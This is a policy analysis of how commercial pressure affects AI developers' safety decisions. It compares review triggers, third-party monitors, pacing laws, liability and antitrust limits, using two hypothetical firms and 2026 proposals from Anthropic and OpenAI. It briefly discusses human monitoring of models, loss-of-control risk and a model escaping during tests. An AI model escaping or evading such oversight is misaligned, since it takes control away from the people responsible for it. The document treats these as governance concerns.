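A review trigger brings in outsiders when the cost of pausing passes the threshold. They read the test records and the case for release, and can demand more tests before the model is released. Nobody has to estimate how far pressure distorts the developer's judgement. Courts treat conflicts of interest similarly. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case, without anyone having to work out whether the shares would have changed the verdict.

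Birch would want to report a low cost of pausing when trying to avoid a review, but a high one when arguing against a new safety law. Requiring it to use the same figure for both would make it riskier to misstate the cost in either direction. Comparing the figure with investor forecasts should work best for listed companies, since US law penalises them for misleading shareholders. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

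The reviewers may also depend financially on the company they review. *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, claims that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A reviewer with that much income at stake might be under more commercial pressure than the developer. An industry fund or a regulator could choose and pay the reviewers instead.

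Third-party monitoring goes further, because someone outside continuously collects readings from every developer. In his September essay, Amodei compares the evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. They would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. He doesn't mention sales or rivals, but evaluators inside a company could easily notice that it had cut its testing the day after a competitor's launch. They would need enough access to see this, though, and the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have let evaluators in without giving them everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets.

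If the monitor is a government, it needs legal authority and published thresholds. In 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific power to block the model and no set criteria, and that Anthropic could in theory have refused. Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* reports that the White House later asked OpenAI to limit a release to users the government had approved. Officials who improvise like this may stop a dangerous model, but they may also favour a company they like, and outsiders would struggle to tell which.

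The four designs would treat Alder and Birch as follows:

| Design | Who measures | Alder | Birch | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracked category | The developer | No change | Fixes its testing schedule and separates the release decision from sales | It catches harmless models, and a halt adds to the pressure |
| Modifier | The developer, with an auditor | One passing test | Two independent passing tests | Nobody knows how much extra evidence is enough |
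| Review trigger | The developer, with an auditor | Makes its own decision | Outsiders check the decision and can require more tests | Birch understates its cost of pausing, or the reviewers depend on it for money |
| Third-party monitoring | A regulator or licensed body | Occasional random checks | The monitor compares actual testing with the original 30-day plan and asks customers how they would manage without the model | The monitor lacks access or authority, or uses its power selectively |

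Alder has to meet every requirement for a High model despite its low readings, because even a developer without close rivals can release too early.

The review trigger seems the best place to start on the developer's route, since it needs only one number and doesn't require proof that pressure weakens safeguards. It does little about delegation, because Birch's reviewers can't make a bank keep its loan officers and can't compare its rehiring plan with other banks' plans. Only a monitor that covers many customers could make that comparison.

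A worrying delegation reading could also lead to a narrower response than halting the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research's report on AI used inside the companies that build it, recommends written policies on who may use such a system and for what purposes. Regulators could extend the idea to customers. For example, if a bank's reviewers caught only 10% of planted errors, the AI might not be allowed to approve loans above $50,000 on its own until the reviewers caught more.

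### What user and revenue thresholds stand for

Lawmakers already use reach and revenue to decide whom their rules cover. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model can count as a systemic risk because of the computing power used to train it, but the European Commission can also designate one on other grounds, including reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

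The number of firms that use a model mainly indicates influence. A fault in a model that 10,000 firms use can affect all of them at once, and its developer has some say over how they work. The number is a poor guide to dependence, because 10,000 firms with trial accounts could lose the model and hardly notice, while 200 hospitals that rely on it might have to cancel operations. It is also a weak indicator of danger, since the most popular model may be a cheap one that is bad at hacking.

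Illinois SB 315 applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and California uses the same figure for the strictest duties in its frontier AI law. Revenue at this level mostly indicates whether a developer can afford to comply. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 20% for one with $50 million. Revenue is an incomplete measure of danger, since a laboratory that is funded by investors and sells nothing could build a very dangerous model without being covered.

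Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, former White House adviser Dean Ball's proposal for a US federal law, matches its duties more closely to the thresholds that trigger them. Companies that spend a lot on AI research would have to publish how they assess and reduce severe risks. Companies with many monthly users would have to publish how they intend their models to behave. Research spending is a reasonable proxy for the ability to build something dangerous, and user numbers for influence over the public.

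Alder and Birch earn the same amount, so none of these thresholds would distinguish them if they also had similar numbers of users. But regulators who already collect revenue and user figures could add the cost of pausing with fairly little extra work.

### Control, gaming and excuses

A framework can fairly require a developer to guard against competitive pressure, even though no developer can control its competitors. Developers can't control how many people want to build biological weapons either, and their frameworks still require safeguards against those people. Birch can also limit its exposure to the pressure by refusing to promise customers a release date, keeping enough cash to survive a delay, and setting the length of its tests before anyone knows when a rival will launch. It can't make the rival wait, so some of the remedies have to cover the whole market.

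Gaming is a more serious worry. Thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a determined developer would find hard to game, and the same applies to reports on pressure. Auditing helps only if the penalty is large enough. If a false report saves a developer *G*, and auditors detect it with probability *p*, then the penalty *F* deters a developer that cares only about money if

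*p* × *F* > *G*

If Birch saves $100 million by avoiding a review, and auditors would catch it one time in five, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too small even if auditors caught every false report. A compulsory delay might work better, because the companies with the strongest motive to cheat would lose the most from it.

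Some indicators are harder to manipulate than others. A company can easily rewrite an internal forecast, but release dates are public and past revenue has to match the company's accounts. A regulator could use the dates and revenue figures to decide which forecasts to check.

Developers might also use a high reading as an excuse, arguing that they have no choice but to relax their safety requirements. Competitor clauses in existing frameworks already let some developers do this in response to rivals. A framework could prevent it by stating that pressure can add requirements but never remove them. Companies would still cite the readings when lobbying for weaker laws, but they already cite pressure, and lawmakers would at least have an audited measure of it.

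### Common standards and pacing laws

On 30 November 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI proposed rules that would bind their competitors as well as themselves.

OpenAI proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, and wants these limits to change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To pass the first of several capability thresholds, developers would mainly have to show that people can still monitor their models. Monitoring has become harder as models have improved. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will take judgement.

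Infocom notes that the proposal doesn't explain who would enforce the standards or what governments would do. According to a TechCrunch report cited by Infocom, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity, the main measure OpenAI suggests, is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own scores, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from internal code. A developer under pressure would have a reason to choose the calculation that kept it below the threshold.

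In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposes legislation with five elements:

1. Developers would assess the risks of training models and using them internally, as well as of releasing them. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), they would also have to report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for biological and cyber threats, loss of control and risks to national security, and a regulator could block a dangerous release.
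3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, with access like an employee's.
4. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei's comparison of this wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction.
5. The law would block training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match.

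None of the five requires anyone to measure commercial pressure, but they could reduce it. Of Birch's $2.1 billion cost of pausing, $1.5 billion comes from customers who leave for a rival. If the law delayed every developer's release by the same two months, those customers would have much less reason to leave, and the cost would fall towards $600 million.

A fixed wait and a safety threshold would affect the race differently, however. Suppose one developer reaches a safety threshold in January and takes three months to build the safeguards it needs. Its rival reaches the threshold in March, copies the published safeguards and is ready in a month. Both continue in April, so the leader has lost its two-month lead. It would have done better to keep its methods secret, which would undermine the race to the top that Amodei wants. Under a fixed three-month wait, the leader would continue in April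 and the rival in June. This protects the leader's position but doesn't ensure safety, because a developer could do very little safety work during the wait. Combining a fixed wait with a safety threshold would help, especially if the law also required or rewarded sharing safety methods.

The wait before using a model to build its successor could slow progress considerably. If each generation takes 120 days and depends entirely on the newest model, a developer completes about three a year. A wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce this to between 1.7 and 2. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep using older models. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) points out that Anthropic's own 14-day wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law. One would expect a company to choose a shorter wait when its rivals don't have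 to wait.

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. WPXI reports Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If each generation took American companies 60 to 90 days longer and nothing else changed, that lead would disappear after two to six generations. Amodei, quoted in The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026), proposes combining domestic rules with measures that slow China down, including blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting models from theft. These measures would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors, and they might push China to build its own chips sooner.

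Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A permanent ban that worked would end the race to build such systems. But whoever broke it first would gain a much larger advantage than from breaking a 90-day wait, so the ban would need stricter enforcement.

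### Liability

Liability can change a developer's incentives without anyone measuring commercial pressure. In the passages thezvi quotes, Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. He also thinks liability isn't enough without regulation.

He is probably right about very large disasters. In the earlier example of a possible $100 billion disaster, a developer with a close rival would wait only if it expected to pay more than 60% of the damage. A company with $20 billion of assets can't pay more than 20%, whatever a court orders. Dean Ball similarly argues in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* that markets and liability often handle unlikely catastrophes badly, and that such risks often need deliberate regulation. Compulsory insurance could somewhat raise the amount a developer could pay, and insurers would then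 have their own reason to ask how the developer makes decisions under pressure.

It is less clear who should pay when a customer misuses a model. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* compares AI to electricity and railways, whose American suppliers have little or no liability for what customers do with them. Ball would still hold a developer responsible if a model escaped during the developer's own tests. But he thinks no company could carry the risk of everything its customers do.

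Dividing liability between an AI's developer and the company using it makes some sense when the company delegates decisions to the AI. A bank that stops checking its AI's loan decisions saves money and knows more about the risk than the developer does. If the bank has to compensate people it wrongly rejects, it has a reason to keep enough reviewers. The developer should pay if it hid the model's error rate. Neither rule would compensate the public for a gradual loss of influence.

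### Cooperation and antitrust law

An agreement among developers to go slower might be illegal in the United States. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their effects. For others, they compare the benefits to competition with the harm.

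*AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the US law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat a joint slowdown as a limit on output. If the court decided that limiting output was the agreement's only purpose, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Companies would face less legal risk if they invested jointly in safety research but each set its own timetable. That would help with the cost of safety work, but it wouldn't address the fear that a rival will launch first.

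Sharing information about dangers carries less antitrust risk. In 2014, US antitrust agencies said companies could generally exchange technical details of cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests the same reasoning could cover model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques, but not necessarily release dates, training budgets or the pace of development.

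Rivals therefore shouldn't exchange several of the indicators a framework would need. If Birch told its closest competitor how much a two-month delay would cost it, both companies could use the figure to coordinate their launches. A regulator or independent monitor could collect each company's figure separately and publish only a total or a broad range, which is another reason not to leave the measuring to the industry.

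Lawyers disagree about how serious the obstacle is. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output overall and are therefore lawful. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge replies that competition economists look first at whether an agreement cuts output, whatever its stated purpose. He thinks the companies should have proposed joint safety protocols and let slower releases follow from them.

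Clubic also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI companies could likewise agree to do no more on safety than a common standard requires. A shared standard should therefore leave each developer free to do more than it requires and to advertise that.

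Amodei asked for a narrow waiver to allow certain safety conversations. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said the companies didn't need one and had been discussing safety for weeks. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* says the companies were reportedly working on an industry standards body. According to Mondaq, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered a meeting to any lab with a concrete concern.

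New guidance from the agencies would reassure companies, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs, who can also bring antitrust cases. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that a lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress. A law that set the pace would be much safer for companies, because they could obey it without making an agreement with each other. American companies can generally lobby for such a law together without breaking antitrust rules.

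### Competition and concentrated power

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, thinks companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time want barriers that protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules. Both have a point, because a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when its rival's model is allowed onto the market, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* explains.

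The experts in the Delphi study rated power centralization about as severe as competitive dynamics, so a policy that reduced one by increasing the other might achieve nothing. Competition also has a direct safety benefit. Birch's rival is two weeks behind, which makes Birch reluctant to pause but also gives its customers an alternative. If Birch's model turned out to be dangerous, they could switch to the rival, and a regulator could withdraw the model without closing their businesses. Alder's customers would have no comparable alternative.

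The trade-off is smaller for some remedies than for others. An agreement among the leading companies to hold back might keep them in the lead. A minimum testing period leaves the number of companies unchanged, and they can still compete on price, quality and safety. The review trigger would slow down companies with close rivals more often than a dominant one, so it could gradually help the dominant company. Running the review alongside the developer's own tests, with a strict deadline for the reviewers, would limit this effect.

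Safety rules can also concentrate the market by imposing fixed costs. Revenue thresholds protect small companies from these costs, but they also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. A better rule might exempt small developers only until one of their models reaches a capability threshold, and then use public money to pay for part of the testing. Regulators could also track market shares and change the rules if smaller developers started to disappear.

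Governments can also accumulate too much power. Amodei wants the US government to be able to halt development of models that are too powerful to contain easily, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. An administration could use that authority against a company that criticised it, or spare one that gave it useful military systems. Written thresholds, published reasons and a quick appeal to a court would make either abuse harder. A developer that had stopped work would also have some assurance that its rivals would face the same test.
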